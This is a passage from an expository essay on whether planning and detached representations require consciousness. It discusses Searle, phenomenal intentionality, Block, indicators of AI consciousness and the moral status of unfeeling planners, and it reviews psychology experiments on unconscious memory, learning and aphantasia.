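Gärdenfors defines detached representations, and the inner environment they make up, without assuming that the animal is aware of either. He treats representations as theoretical terms, like forces in Newtonian mechanics, which scientists introduce to predict and explain what they observe.

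Gärdenfors (1995), in *Speaking About the Inner Environment*, also separates mind from consciousness, since much learning and memory is unconscious. He then proposes, as a metaphor, that consciousness is "perception" in the inner environment. Someone who daydreams shuts out her surroundings and attends to the inner environment. Taken literally, the proposal would leave out the experience of seeing a mouse that is right there. But it explains consciousness in terms of the inner environment, so his definition of the inner environment still does not depend on consciousness.

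Brinck and Gärdenfors are less careful to avoid presupposing consciousness. They write that a subject with indexical self-awareness "experiences itself as being placed in space and time", and they treat the unity of the inner world and the unity of consciousness as the same. Their argument about the rat and its map needs neither assumption, because a component that registers the rat's location and changes as the rat moves would be enough, whether or not the rat experiences itself as being there.

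### Searle's connection principle

The philosopher John Searle argues in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) that an unconscious state can be about something, and so be a representation, only if it could in principle become conscious. He calls this the Connection Principle. It relies on the idea that a mental state represents a thing under some aspect, which he calls the state's aspectual shape. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but someone who does not know this can want to see one and not the other.

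Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons cannot fully specify an aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists except neurons and their activity.
4. An unconscious state must therefore get its aspectual shape from its relation to something else.
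5. The only suitable relation is that the state could become a conscious thought or experience.

A sleeping woman's belief that her train leaves on Friday passes this test, because she can think it consciously when she wakes. The rules that theories of vision attribute to the brain fail it if nobody could ever become conscious of them. Searle would replace such rules with two explanations, one of how neurons produce a pattern of behaviour and another of what the pattern does for the organism.

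The principle would divide the designs described earlier in an odd way. Grush thinks that an emulator running offline produces conscious motor imagery, so its states might count as representations in a person, but the same circuit in a robot that could never be conscious would represent nothing. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel points out that Searle claims both that only a being that could have conscious states can have states about anything, and that each of those states must itself be potentially conscious. The first claim matters more for architecture, because it would require the whole system to have a capacity for consciousness.

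Ludwig thinks the Connection Principle is true but that this argument for it fails. Searle accepts that neural activity is causally sufficient for every mental fact. If neural activity can produce an aspectual shape in a conscious state, he needs a reason why it cannot do so in an unconscious one, and assuming that it cannot begs the question. If neural activity can never produce an aspectual shape, it cannot produce one in conscious states either, which contradicts what Searle accepts.

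The fifth step is also weak. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle relies on potential consciousness only because he can think of nothing else that would distinguish real aboutness from an imitation. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"* (1996) offers an alternative in Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, which explains aboutness without mentioning consciousness. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive and reproduce. In Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the mechanisms that use it. A rat's map is about a maze because those mechanisms normally succeed in guiding the rat only when the map corresponds to the maze.

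A functional theory can also address aspectual shape. Suppose a traveller has separate components for "the 9.15" and "the slow train", and has not learned that they are the same train. If she hears that the slow train is cancelled, she will still go to the station for the 9.15. Her behaviour depends on how she represents the train as well as on which train it is. Searle would probably reply that this describes only the effects of aspectual shape. But then he needs to explain what else aspectual shape involves without simply putting consciousness into the definition, which is what the philosopher Robert Van Gulick accused him of doing.

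### Content that comes from experience

Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that experience alone determines a widespread kind of aboutness, which they call phenomenal intentionality. If two creatures had exactly alike experiences throughout their lives, both could have the experience of seeing a crooked picture, even if one of them were a brain in a vat. Either experience would be accurate only if there were a crooked picture in front of the creature. According to Horgan and Tienson, the experience sets this condition whatever the creature's surroundings are.

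Horgan and Tienson extend the claim to things that are out of sight. Someone who is cooking while deep in a philosophical discussion reaches for a tool in a cabinet. She has not put the thought into words, but they hold that there is something it is like to think that the tool is just there. If they are right, some representations of absent things are experiences. It does not follow that all of them must be, or that the feeling guides her hand.

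The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the view that content, meaning what a state represents, comes from experience. In the weak version, only some states get their content from experience. In the moderate version, any other states with content get it at least partly from these. In the strong version, which Angela Mendelovici defended in 2018, no other states have content. Only the moderate and strong versions threaten a functional specification. Even these need not rule out a merely possible system that represents things without experience, because the Encyclopedia defines them as claims about states that actually exist.

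Defenders also disagree about unconscious states. Horgan and Tienson accept that some unconscious processing is about things, but Mendelovici denies it. So if a rat does not experience its replay of a maze, the replay might be a representation on Horgan and Tienson's view but not on Mendelovici's.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality most commonly argue from how precise content is. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, explains that any state that tracks rabbits also tracks undetached rabbit parts, since the two always occur together. Evolution cannot favor tracking one over the other, because both are equally useful to track. Yet a person can think about a rabbit without thinking about a collection of rabbit parts. Defenders conclude that only experience can determine which of the two a thought is about.

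Functional theories can distinguish properties that merely happen to occur together. Ganson's test, for example, separates poison from bright colours in dart frogs. But the test cannot separate rabbits from rabit parts, because nobody can produce a rabbit without its parts. The best reply to this problem is probably that a fox's representation of a rabbit is no more precise than the fox needs it to be. None of the experiments on planning requires an animal to distinguish rabbits from their parts. The reply is less convincing for human thought, where the functional account is incomplete.

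Anyone who thinks that the mind is physical also has a reason to reject the argument from precision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument assumes that all the physical facts together do not determine content. If experience does determine it, experience cannot be wholly physical.

Woodward regards imprecise content as a symptom of a deeper problem, that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. It is hard to see what experiment could decide this. But as the Encyclopedia notes, phenomenal intentionality and functional theories could both be true if experience itself consists in tracking things or in playing a certain functional role. An engineer who built the right functional organisation would then have built experience too, without needing to mention it in the design.

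Another argument starts from the idea, shared by Brinck and Gärdenfors, that representations are for somebody. Tree rings represent a tree's age to a botanist, but only because the botanist has a further representation of the rings. Some philosophers hold that a conscious state needs no further representation, because it presents its content to its subject directly. Millikan's theory offers a more modest substitute, in which a map is for the mechanisms that use it. Kriegel doubts that this amounts to being for somebody, since a mechanism is only a part of a person, and a map can be available to it while nothing is present to anyone. He is probably right, but planning seems to need only the modest kind, since a route can guide a rat if the mechanisms that steer the rat can use it.

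### Goals and beliefs supplied by an observer

A different worry is that goals and beliefs exist only in someone's description of a system. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues needs an observer to say what counts as success. Apart from a technical choice, their definition of a good regulator treats agent and environment alike, so an observer could describe the room as regulating the thermostat. A robot's goal may come from its designer's specification, and an animal's may represent a biologist's hypothesis about how it evolved. If every goal depends on an observer in this way, so does every plan, and the people who supply the goals are conscious.

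A planner's goal depends less on the observer than a thermostat's does, because the planner has a component that functions as a goal. The planner predicts the results of possible actions, compares them with this component, and acts on the comparison. Changing the component changes where the system goes, as when someone chose a new destination for the robot Toto. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting but does not predict the results of alternative actions.

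Goals can also be identified without an observer by looking at evolutionary history. Jays hide food because hiding it helped earlier jays to survive, and this would be true even if nobody had ever watched them. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a problem for theories that rely on history by imagining that lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of him. A jay that arose in this way would hide food as well as any other jay, but according to Millikan's theory its states would have no functions and represent nothing. Trained networks do have a history of selection, although people chose the standard of success.

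A state's history can also support several descriptions of its function. The state that makes a frog snap might have the function of catching flies, catching food, or catching small dark moving things. Choosing one of these looks like an observer's decision, and functional theorists still disagree about how to choose. Even if an observer must decide, that would make the description depend on the observer's mind, not on any experience in the frog.

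### What a functional definition leaves open

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning and the rational control of action and speech. This functional notion resembles very wide response breadth. The widely used states in Anthropic's models, such as the one that represents France, are candidates for access consciousness, but this does not show that they are felt.

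Block used two examples to show that people might have access to information without experiencing it, or experience something without having access to it. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see. Block imagined such a person learning to prompt himself to guess, until he simply knew that there was an X in his blind area. He could then reason and act on this knowledge without any visual experience of the X. In the second example, someone deep in conversation notices at noon that a drill has been running outside for some time. She may have been hearing it all along, although until then the sound was not available to her reasoning.

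Philosophers dispute both examples. Those who think that experience consists in access would deny that either is a case of access and experience occurring separately. But the examples show that "available for reasoning and action" does not mean the same as "felt", so a functional definition of planning leaves open whether a planner feels anything.

A definition of decoupled representation that doesn't mention consciousness leaves open whether every system that meets it is conscious. A biologist can define an animal with a heart without mentioning kidneys, even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. Similarly, decoupled representation might always come with experience, either because of a law of nature or because experience is a form of functional organisation. Deciding whether it does requires a theory of consciousness as well as a definition.

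### Learning as a marker of consciousness

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka proposed that what they call unlimited associative learning marks the point at which evolution had produced consciousness. They described it in a 2020 paper with the philosopher Jonathan Birch. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, connect a stimulus with a reward that arrives after a gap, build one learned association on another, and quickly revise the value of what it has learned. They argue that these abilities require many of the features that researchers associate with consciousness, such as selective attention, a unified perception of objects and a distinction between self and world.

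Connecting a stimulus with a later reward requires a memory of something absent, and revising values resembles what rats do after outcome devaluation. But a cue triggers the memory, and the animal does not have to plan or run anything offline. In their theory, this limited decoupling is only evidence of consciousness. They do not equate the learning with experience, and an individual that cannot learn this way might still be conscious.

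The evidence is stronger for animals than for machines. Lind's two equations for a simulated raven let one learned value build on another, and hardly anyone would say that a computer running them feels anything. Ginsburg and Jablonka can reply that he simulated only one of the abilities, and that in animals the whole group evolved together. But an engineer can add the abilities separately, so that connection need not hold in machines.

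### The midbrain and the insect brain

In 2007, the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that consciousness does not require a cerebral cortex. He thinks the upper brainstem, which includes the midbrain, combines information about where things are, what the animal needs and what it could do. In his view, this forms a kind of simulation of the body in its surroundings, which the animal uses to select its next action. Some of his evidence came from children born with little or no cortex, who are awake at times and smile, laugh and fuss in response to what happens around them. However, some cortex often survives in these children, and a critic can say that they express emotions without feeling them.

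Merker treats the simulation as a basis of experience, not just a sign of it. The simulation mostly represents what is present, so his theory requires neither detached representation nor planning for experience. His argument also gives no reason to think they are sufficient, since a system could search through routes without a unified simulation of its body and surroundings.

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein extended this reasoning to insects in 2016. They argued that structures in the insect brain do what the midbrain does in vertebrates, and concluded that insects probably have experiences. They contrasted insects with nematode worms, which move around more when hungry but, unlike ants and bees, do not seem to head for places where they found food before.

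Barron and Klein treat an animal's search for things it cannot sense as evidence that it has an integrated model of itself in space, and they hold that having such a model is sufficient for experience. Cruse and Wehner's objection to honeybee maps applies to this evidence too, since separate memories might be enough to explain the search. The step from the model to experience depends on Merker being right about vertebrates. It also assumes that two brains that perform the same function both feel something, which Block's distinction leaves open.

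### Lists of indicators

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a more cautious approach to artificial systems in 2023. They drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. Some of these closely match the parts of a planner:

- The indicators from global workspace theory include making information available to all of a system's specialised parts, which would give it response breadth.
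- The indicator for embodiment is a model of how the system's outputs affect its inputs, used in perception or control. An emulator is such a model.
- The indicator for agency is learning from feedback and selecting outputs in pursuit of goals, especially when goals compete. A model-free learner could meet at least part of it.

None of the indicators is detachment or planning as such. Butlin and his colleagues treat each indicator as evidence that a system is conscious, but none as necessary or as sufficient on its own. In 2023, they found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems they examined, but no obvious technical barrier to building a system with many of the indicators. In a 2025 article, they and others again presented the indicators as a way to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious.

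The method assumes, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If that is false, a machine could have every indicator without being conscious. The indicators are also weaker evidence of consciousness in a system that someone has designed to have them, or that has learned from people's descriptions of their experiences to talk as if it had such experiences.

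### Whether an unfeeling planner could matter morally

Whether a planner feels anything may determine how we ought to treat it. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider. On this view, a planner that felt nothing would have no moral claim on us, however far ahead it planned.

Shelly Kagan disagrees in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks agency might be enough for moral standing, even in a being that feels nothing. If a robot had aims of its own and had been working toward one of them for years, it seems at least possible that ruining its plans for no reason would wrong it.

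Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini make a related argument from theories of well-being. One such theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the individual gets what it wants. On this view, a man who wants real friends is badly off if his friends secretly despise him, even if he never finds out. If he can be harmed without feeling it, a system that has desires but no feelings could apparently be harmed in a similar way. But the man is conscious, and his desires may matter only because they belong to a conscious being.

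David Chalmers takes a position between Singer's and Kagan's. He imagines beings that are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion, and thinks it would be wrong to kill one for a trivial benefit. But he is inclined to think that a being with no consciousness would have no moral status.

The worry about observers matters more here than in a laboratory. An engineer can usefully describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, but nobody thinks we have an obligation to the thermostat to keep the room warm. Requiring the kind of goal a planner has would exclude the thermostat but not MURPHY, which compared imagined positions of its arm with a target. Yet it is hard to believe that Mel wronged MURPHY whenever he switched it off.

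Those who think agency could be a basis for moral status therefore usually require more than planning. In 2024, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues discussed "robust agency", which involves states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions and, in more demanding forms, the ability to reflect on one's own aims. They claimed only that the possibility that robust agency is enough without consciousness deserves some weight. These conditions would probably exclude MURPHY. But if frustrating a goal does not harm a system that feels nothing, it is hard to see why it would harm the system if it could also think about that goal.

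## Experiments on memory and planning without awareness

People can report what they saw, so psychologists can test whether anyone holds and uses information about an absent thing while denying any awareness of it. If some people do, then a human brain can hold at least some such information unconsciously. Most of the evidence concerns memory over a few seconds, and much less concerns planning.

### How psychologists measure awareness

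In a typical experiment, a researcher shows a picture for a few hundredths of a second and then replaces it with a mask, a pattern that makes the picture hard to see. In another method, continuous flash suppression, the researcher shows the picture to one eye and patches of colour that change about ten times a second to the other. The patches can keep the picture out of awareness for several seconds.

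Some researchers then ask people to rate what they saw, usually from 1 (nothing) to 4 (clear). Others use an objective test, asking people whether there was a picture or which one it was, and count them as unaware only if they do no better than chance.

Ratings depend on how cautious a person is. Suppose two people look for faint squares, and on some trials there is no square. Anna says "seen" on 69% of the trials with a square and 31% of those without. Ben says it on 31% and 7%. Psychologists measure sensitivity as

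- d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts each proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Both people have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling squares from blanks. But Ben calls 69% of the squares unseen and Anna only 31%. Some of Ben's "unseen" squares are probably ones that Anna would have called seen.

A few mislabelled trials can look like unconscious memory. Suppose people are right 90% of the time about pictures they saw and 50% of the time about pictures they missed. If they actually saw one in eight of the pictures they reported as unseen, they will score 55% on those pictures.

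Objective tests can also mislead if they are short. A person who can identify 60% of the pictures will get 10 or fewer right out of 20 about a quarter of the time. An experimenter who keeps only the people who scored at chance will therefore keep some who can see the pictures. In *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017) argue that researchers who are free to choose among such methods will inevitably overestimate what people can do unconsciously.

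A strict objective test may err in the other direction, because unconscious processing could help people guess correctly. A briefly shown picture can speed up or slow down the response to the next one. In *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (Micher, Mazenko and Lamy, 2024), the first picture affected only fast responses when people rated it invisible, but affected slow responses as well when they had seen it. Their reports of seeing nothing therefore seem accurate, at least in this task, even though people can often guess the identity of such pictures better than chance.

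### Learning across a gap

In eyeblink conditioning, a person repeatedly hears a sound and then feels a puff of air in the eye, and gradually starts to blink at the sound. In delay conditioning, the sound is still on when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the sound stops up to about a second before the puff, so something in the brain has to persist through the gap.

In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire used two sounds, only one of which predicted the puff, and afterwards gave people a questionnaire to find out who had noticed this. In trace conditioning, the seven people who had noticed learned to blink mainly at the right sound, and the seven who had not noticed did not. In delay conditioning, people learned whether or not they had noticed. Clark and Squire also tested four patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus. According to *A neural model of normal and abnormal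 learning and memory consolidation*, the patients learned normally in delay conditioning but failed in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning requires conscious knowledge of the relation between sound and puff.

People who notice the relation may differ in other ways from people who don't, for example by paying more attention. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Clark and Squire therefore tried to control who noticed. They gave some people a demanding second task, which stopped them from learning in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning. But a demanding task takes up attention and memory as well as making people less likely to notice the relation. In later experiments, asking people to predict the puff improved both their knowledge and their conditioning, while asking them to predict their own blinks made both worse. Knowledge and conditioning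 also developed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other.

Other researchers have not found the same difference between trace and delay conditioning. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments that followed the procedure of Clark and Squire's group. Only people who had noticed the relation between the stimuli became conditioned, with or without a gap. If this result holds, the gap is not what makes awareness important. But others have found delay conditioning without awareness when the sounds were simple. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, the dispute is mostly about delay conditioning, and few researchers doubt that people need awareness for trace conditioning.

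Research on sleep suggests that people can learn to link two stimuli across a gap in time without being aware of them. In 2012, Anat Arzi, Noam Sobel and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and followed each tone, after a gap, with a pleasant or unpleasant smell. People sniff more deeply at pleasant smells, and the sleepers began to sniff more deeply at the tones that had preceded those smells. The effect lasted into the next morning, although they did not know they had learned anything. They might still have been briefly aware of the tones and smells during the night and forgotten them.

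Fruit flies can also learn to avoid a smell that ends several seconds before an electric shock. Either flies have some awareness of the relation between the smell and the shock, or trace conditioning does not require awareness in every animal. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, learning across a gap is one of several abilities that together indicate consciousness, so the flies' success would not be enough to show that they are conscious.

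In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues used trace conditioning with people in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, who cannot report what they experience. Some of them learned, and activity in the muscles around the eye increased as the puff of air approached. Healthy people under a general anaesthetic did not learn. Bekinschtein and colleagues suggested that the patients were partly conscious. The patients who learned more were also more likely to recover, which fits this suggestion but could equally mean that their brains were less damaged. Inferring awareness from the learning assumes that trace conditioning requires awareness, so these patients cannot also be evidence for that assumption.

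If Clark and Squire are right, people need awareness for trace conditioning, even though it does not require much architecture. A machine with one lasting state, like the one that stores which lamp was lit, could keep a record of the first stimulus until the second arrives.

### Remembering something unseen

Working memory is the ability to hold information for a few seconds in order to use it. Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto (2011), in *Working memory without consciousness*, showed people a faint striped pattern to remember, masked it, and later showed them a clearly visible one. People had to say whether the visible pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from the masked one. In some experiments they had to remember the masked pattern for 5 seconds, or look at another pattern in the meantime. They did better than the 50% expected from guessing, even on trials where they gave the masked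 pattern the lowest visibility rating. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, planned a similar experiment on the basis that accuracy on those trials was about 58%.

People may have labelled some patterns as unseen when they had faintly seen them, and this could explain such a small effect. Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, point out that people in Soto's experiments reported seeing the pattern on roughly half of the trials. A cautious person might easily have given the lowest rating to a pattern that was only slightly fainter than the ones she reported seeing.

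Soto then repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with David Shanks, a long-standing critic of claims about unconscious learning. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Vadillo, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 531 people in 19 laboratories, who each did 720 trials with a 2-second delay. Accuracy on unseen trials was 55%. People who were better at detecting whether there had been a pattern also remembered it somewhat better (correlation 0.228). From this relation, the researchers estimated that someone with no ability to detect the pattern would be right 52.1% of the time.

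So less than half of the advantage over guessing remains after adjusting for people's ability to detect the pattern. Even those 2.1 points could be too high if the measure of detection were unreliable, because some people who scored zero would have been able to detect the pattern, and their better memory would raise the estimate. Vadillo and colleagues checked for this and report that their measures were highly reliable. They conclude that working memory can use unconscious information, but FORRT's *Working memory without consciousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed".

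People do much better when they only have to remember a location. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) showed 17 people a small square in one of 20 places. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, they had to report where it had been. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. They were right on 69.1% of the trials where they had seen the square and 22.4% of those where they said they had not. Accuracy on unseen trials was still 21.1% after the longest delay, and showing a visible square in another place during the delay made no clear difference.

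If mislabelling alone were responsible, about 27% of the "unseen" squares would have to have been seen, assuming that people located these as accurately as other squares they had seen. Most correct answers on unseen trials would then have come from squares that people had seen, so brain activity on those trials should look much like activity on seen trials. Trübutschek and colleagues recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces and found little resemblance. Certain brain rhythms stayed weaker throughout the delay on seen trials, but not on unseen trials, even when people later gave the right answer.

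The recordings also count against the explanation that people guess the location at once and then consciously remember their guess. Remembering a guess should have produced the same lasting change in rhythms. But Trübutschek and colleagues acknowledge that one of the comparisons was too noisy to be conclusive. In a second experiment, with 21 people, remembering five digits instead of one made answers about unseen squares less precise without affecting answers about seen ones. Memory for unseen squares therefore seems to depend partly on the same resources as conscious memory.

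Persuh and colleagues object that an unseen square might make the mask look slightly brighter in one place, a possibility the recordings do not rule out. People would then consciously see the brighter spot and know where the square had been, while truthfully reporting that they saw no square.

On unseen trials, the researchers could detect the square's location in the recordings for only about half a second. They proposed that the brain stores the location as temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons, from which later activity can recover it. If they are right, an internal state can last without sustained neural activity. Gambarota and colleagues dispute that such memories involve no sustained activity. They tested 24 people with a 0.9-second interval, and in the 14 with enough usable recordings, a sign of active storage was stronger when people remembered an unseen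 pattern correctly. But they counted a pattern as unseen if people had not seen its tilt, even if those people had noticed something there.

### Working with unseen information

Planning requires rearranging and comparing stored information. In 2019, Trübutschek and colleagues asked people to remember a square's location and sometimes to report where it would be if rotated clockwise or anticlockwise. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* explains that people did this better than chance even when they had not seen the square. But according to CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work*, their brains showed signs of conscious processing when they had to rotate the location. They may have become aware of a likely location at that moment and rotated it consciously.

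People also find it harder to control their attention when they have not seen what they are looking for. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson, 2025), 27 people had to remember the height of one of two shapes for 3 to 5 seconds. Before the shapes appeared, a letter indicated which side the target would be on, and it was usually right. When people saw the shapes, a wrong letter lowered their d′ from 3.19 to 2.32, which is still very good. When they didn't see the shapes, they did better than chance only if the letter was right.

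Experiments that seemed to show unconscious arithmetic have been hard to replicate. In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide short sums and then showed people a number to read aloud. People read the number faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum. The researchers had excluded participants who scored above chance on an awareness test, but this method can leave in some people who saw the sums. Other researchers have also had difficulty repeating the result. In another experiment, an unseen instruction seemed to make people add unseen digits, but two large preregistered experiments with better control over what people saw failed to reproduce this.

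A 2006 experiment by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues came closer to planning, because people had to compare alternatives. They gave people 12 facts about each of four imaginary cars. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams. Those who solved anagrams chose the best car more often, and Dijksterhuis inferred that they had unconsciously weighed the facts while working on the anagrams. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 people and found no such advantage.

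Sleep may help people solve problems, perhaps through something like the replay in rats. In 2019, Kristin Sanders and colleagues gave people several puzzles in the evening and played a different sound with each one. While the people slept, the researchers quietly repeated the sounds for half of the unsolved puzzles. The next day, people solved 32% of these puzzles and 21% of the other unsolved ones. The sounds could just have strengthened people's memory of the puzzles, making them easier to solve when awake.

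Gulz's definition of planning requires putting together several steps to reach a goal. None of these experiments shows a person doing this unconsciously, but they don't rule it out either, since no experiment seems to have tested it directly.

### Planning without pictures in the mind

About 4% of people have aphantasia, meaning they cannot form visual images at will. *Beyond self-report* finds very little evidence that this impairs their thinking. In 2022, Zoë Pounder, Juha Silvanto and colleagues compared 20 people with aphantasia and 20 others on several tasks that seem to require imagery. In one, a planning task, people had to work out in their heads how many moves it would take to rearrange some coloured balls. The people with aphantasia were as accurate as the others, but slower on problems with more moves.

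*Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* cites evidence that aphantasia does affect how people remember their own lives and imagine future events. People with aphantasia also have a weaker emotional response to frightening stories, but not to frightening pictures.

Nanay (2020), in *Unconscious mental imagery*, argues that at least some people with aphantasia have visual images without being conscious of them. An experiment reported in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* offers some support. People with strong and weak imagery remembered pictures over short delays, and the researchers could reconstruct the pictures equally well from brain scans of activity in both groups' visual cortex.

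That activity isn't necessarily an image, though. In 2025, Shuai Chang, Joel Pearson and colleagues asked people with and without aphantasia to imagine patterns. From activity in the visual cortex, they could tell equally well in both groups which pattern someone was trying to imagine. But in people with aphantasia, this activity did not match the activity produced by seeing the patterns. Their brains seem to represent the pattern in a different format, which may contain less visual detail. In an earlier study, Pearson and Rebecca Keogh asked people to imagine a pattern, then showed each eye a different one. People are normally more likely to see the pattern they tried to imagine, but people with aphantasia were not. An unconscious image that worked like a conscious one would probably have produced the usual effect.

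People could also use words or a sense of where things are instead of pictures. Whichever they use, people with aphantasia can plan moves they have not made, so using a representation offline does not require an experience like seeing. This is not evidence of planning without consciousness, because someone can be aware of considering a move without picturing it.

### Unseen information in conscious people

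Most of these experiments remove awareness of one thing from a person who is conscious of much else. Someone who remembers an unseen square has consciously understood the instructions, attends to the screen, and consciously sees the signal to answer. Even perfect memory for unseen squares would not show that her brain could do the task if she were conscious of nothing. Block's distinction between access and experience adds a difficulty, because a person may have experienced something she cannot report.

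Failures are hard to interpret too. Masked pictures are brief and faint, so people may fail to use them because the signal is weak rather than because it is unconscious. Persuh and colleagues suggest testing people with blindsight, the condition in Block's example of the man with a blind area, because researchers can show them bright objects for as long as necessary. When Persuh and colleagues wrote, they knew of no blindsight study that had asked people to manipulate the information after a long delay.

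General anaesthesia lets researchers compare a conscious brain with an apparently unconscious one, but the drugs also disrupt communication between brain areas and weaken memory. If an anaesthetised person cannot learn, any of these changes could be the cause.

Researchers also cannot apply their findings about people directly to other systems. Even if people can add only digits that they are aware of, a pocket calculator adds digits, presumably without being aware of them. People may need awareness for a task because of how the human brain is organised. A system organised differently might do the same task without ever being conscious, and comparisons between seen and unseen pictures in people cannot rule this out.
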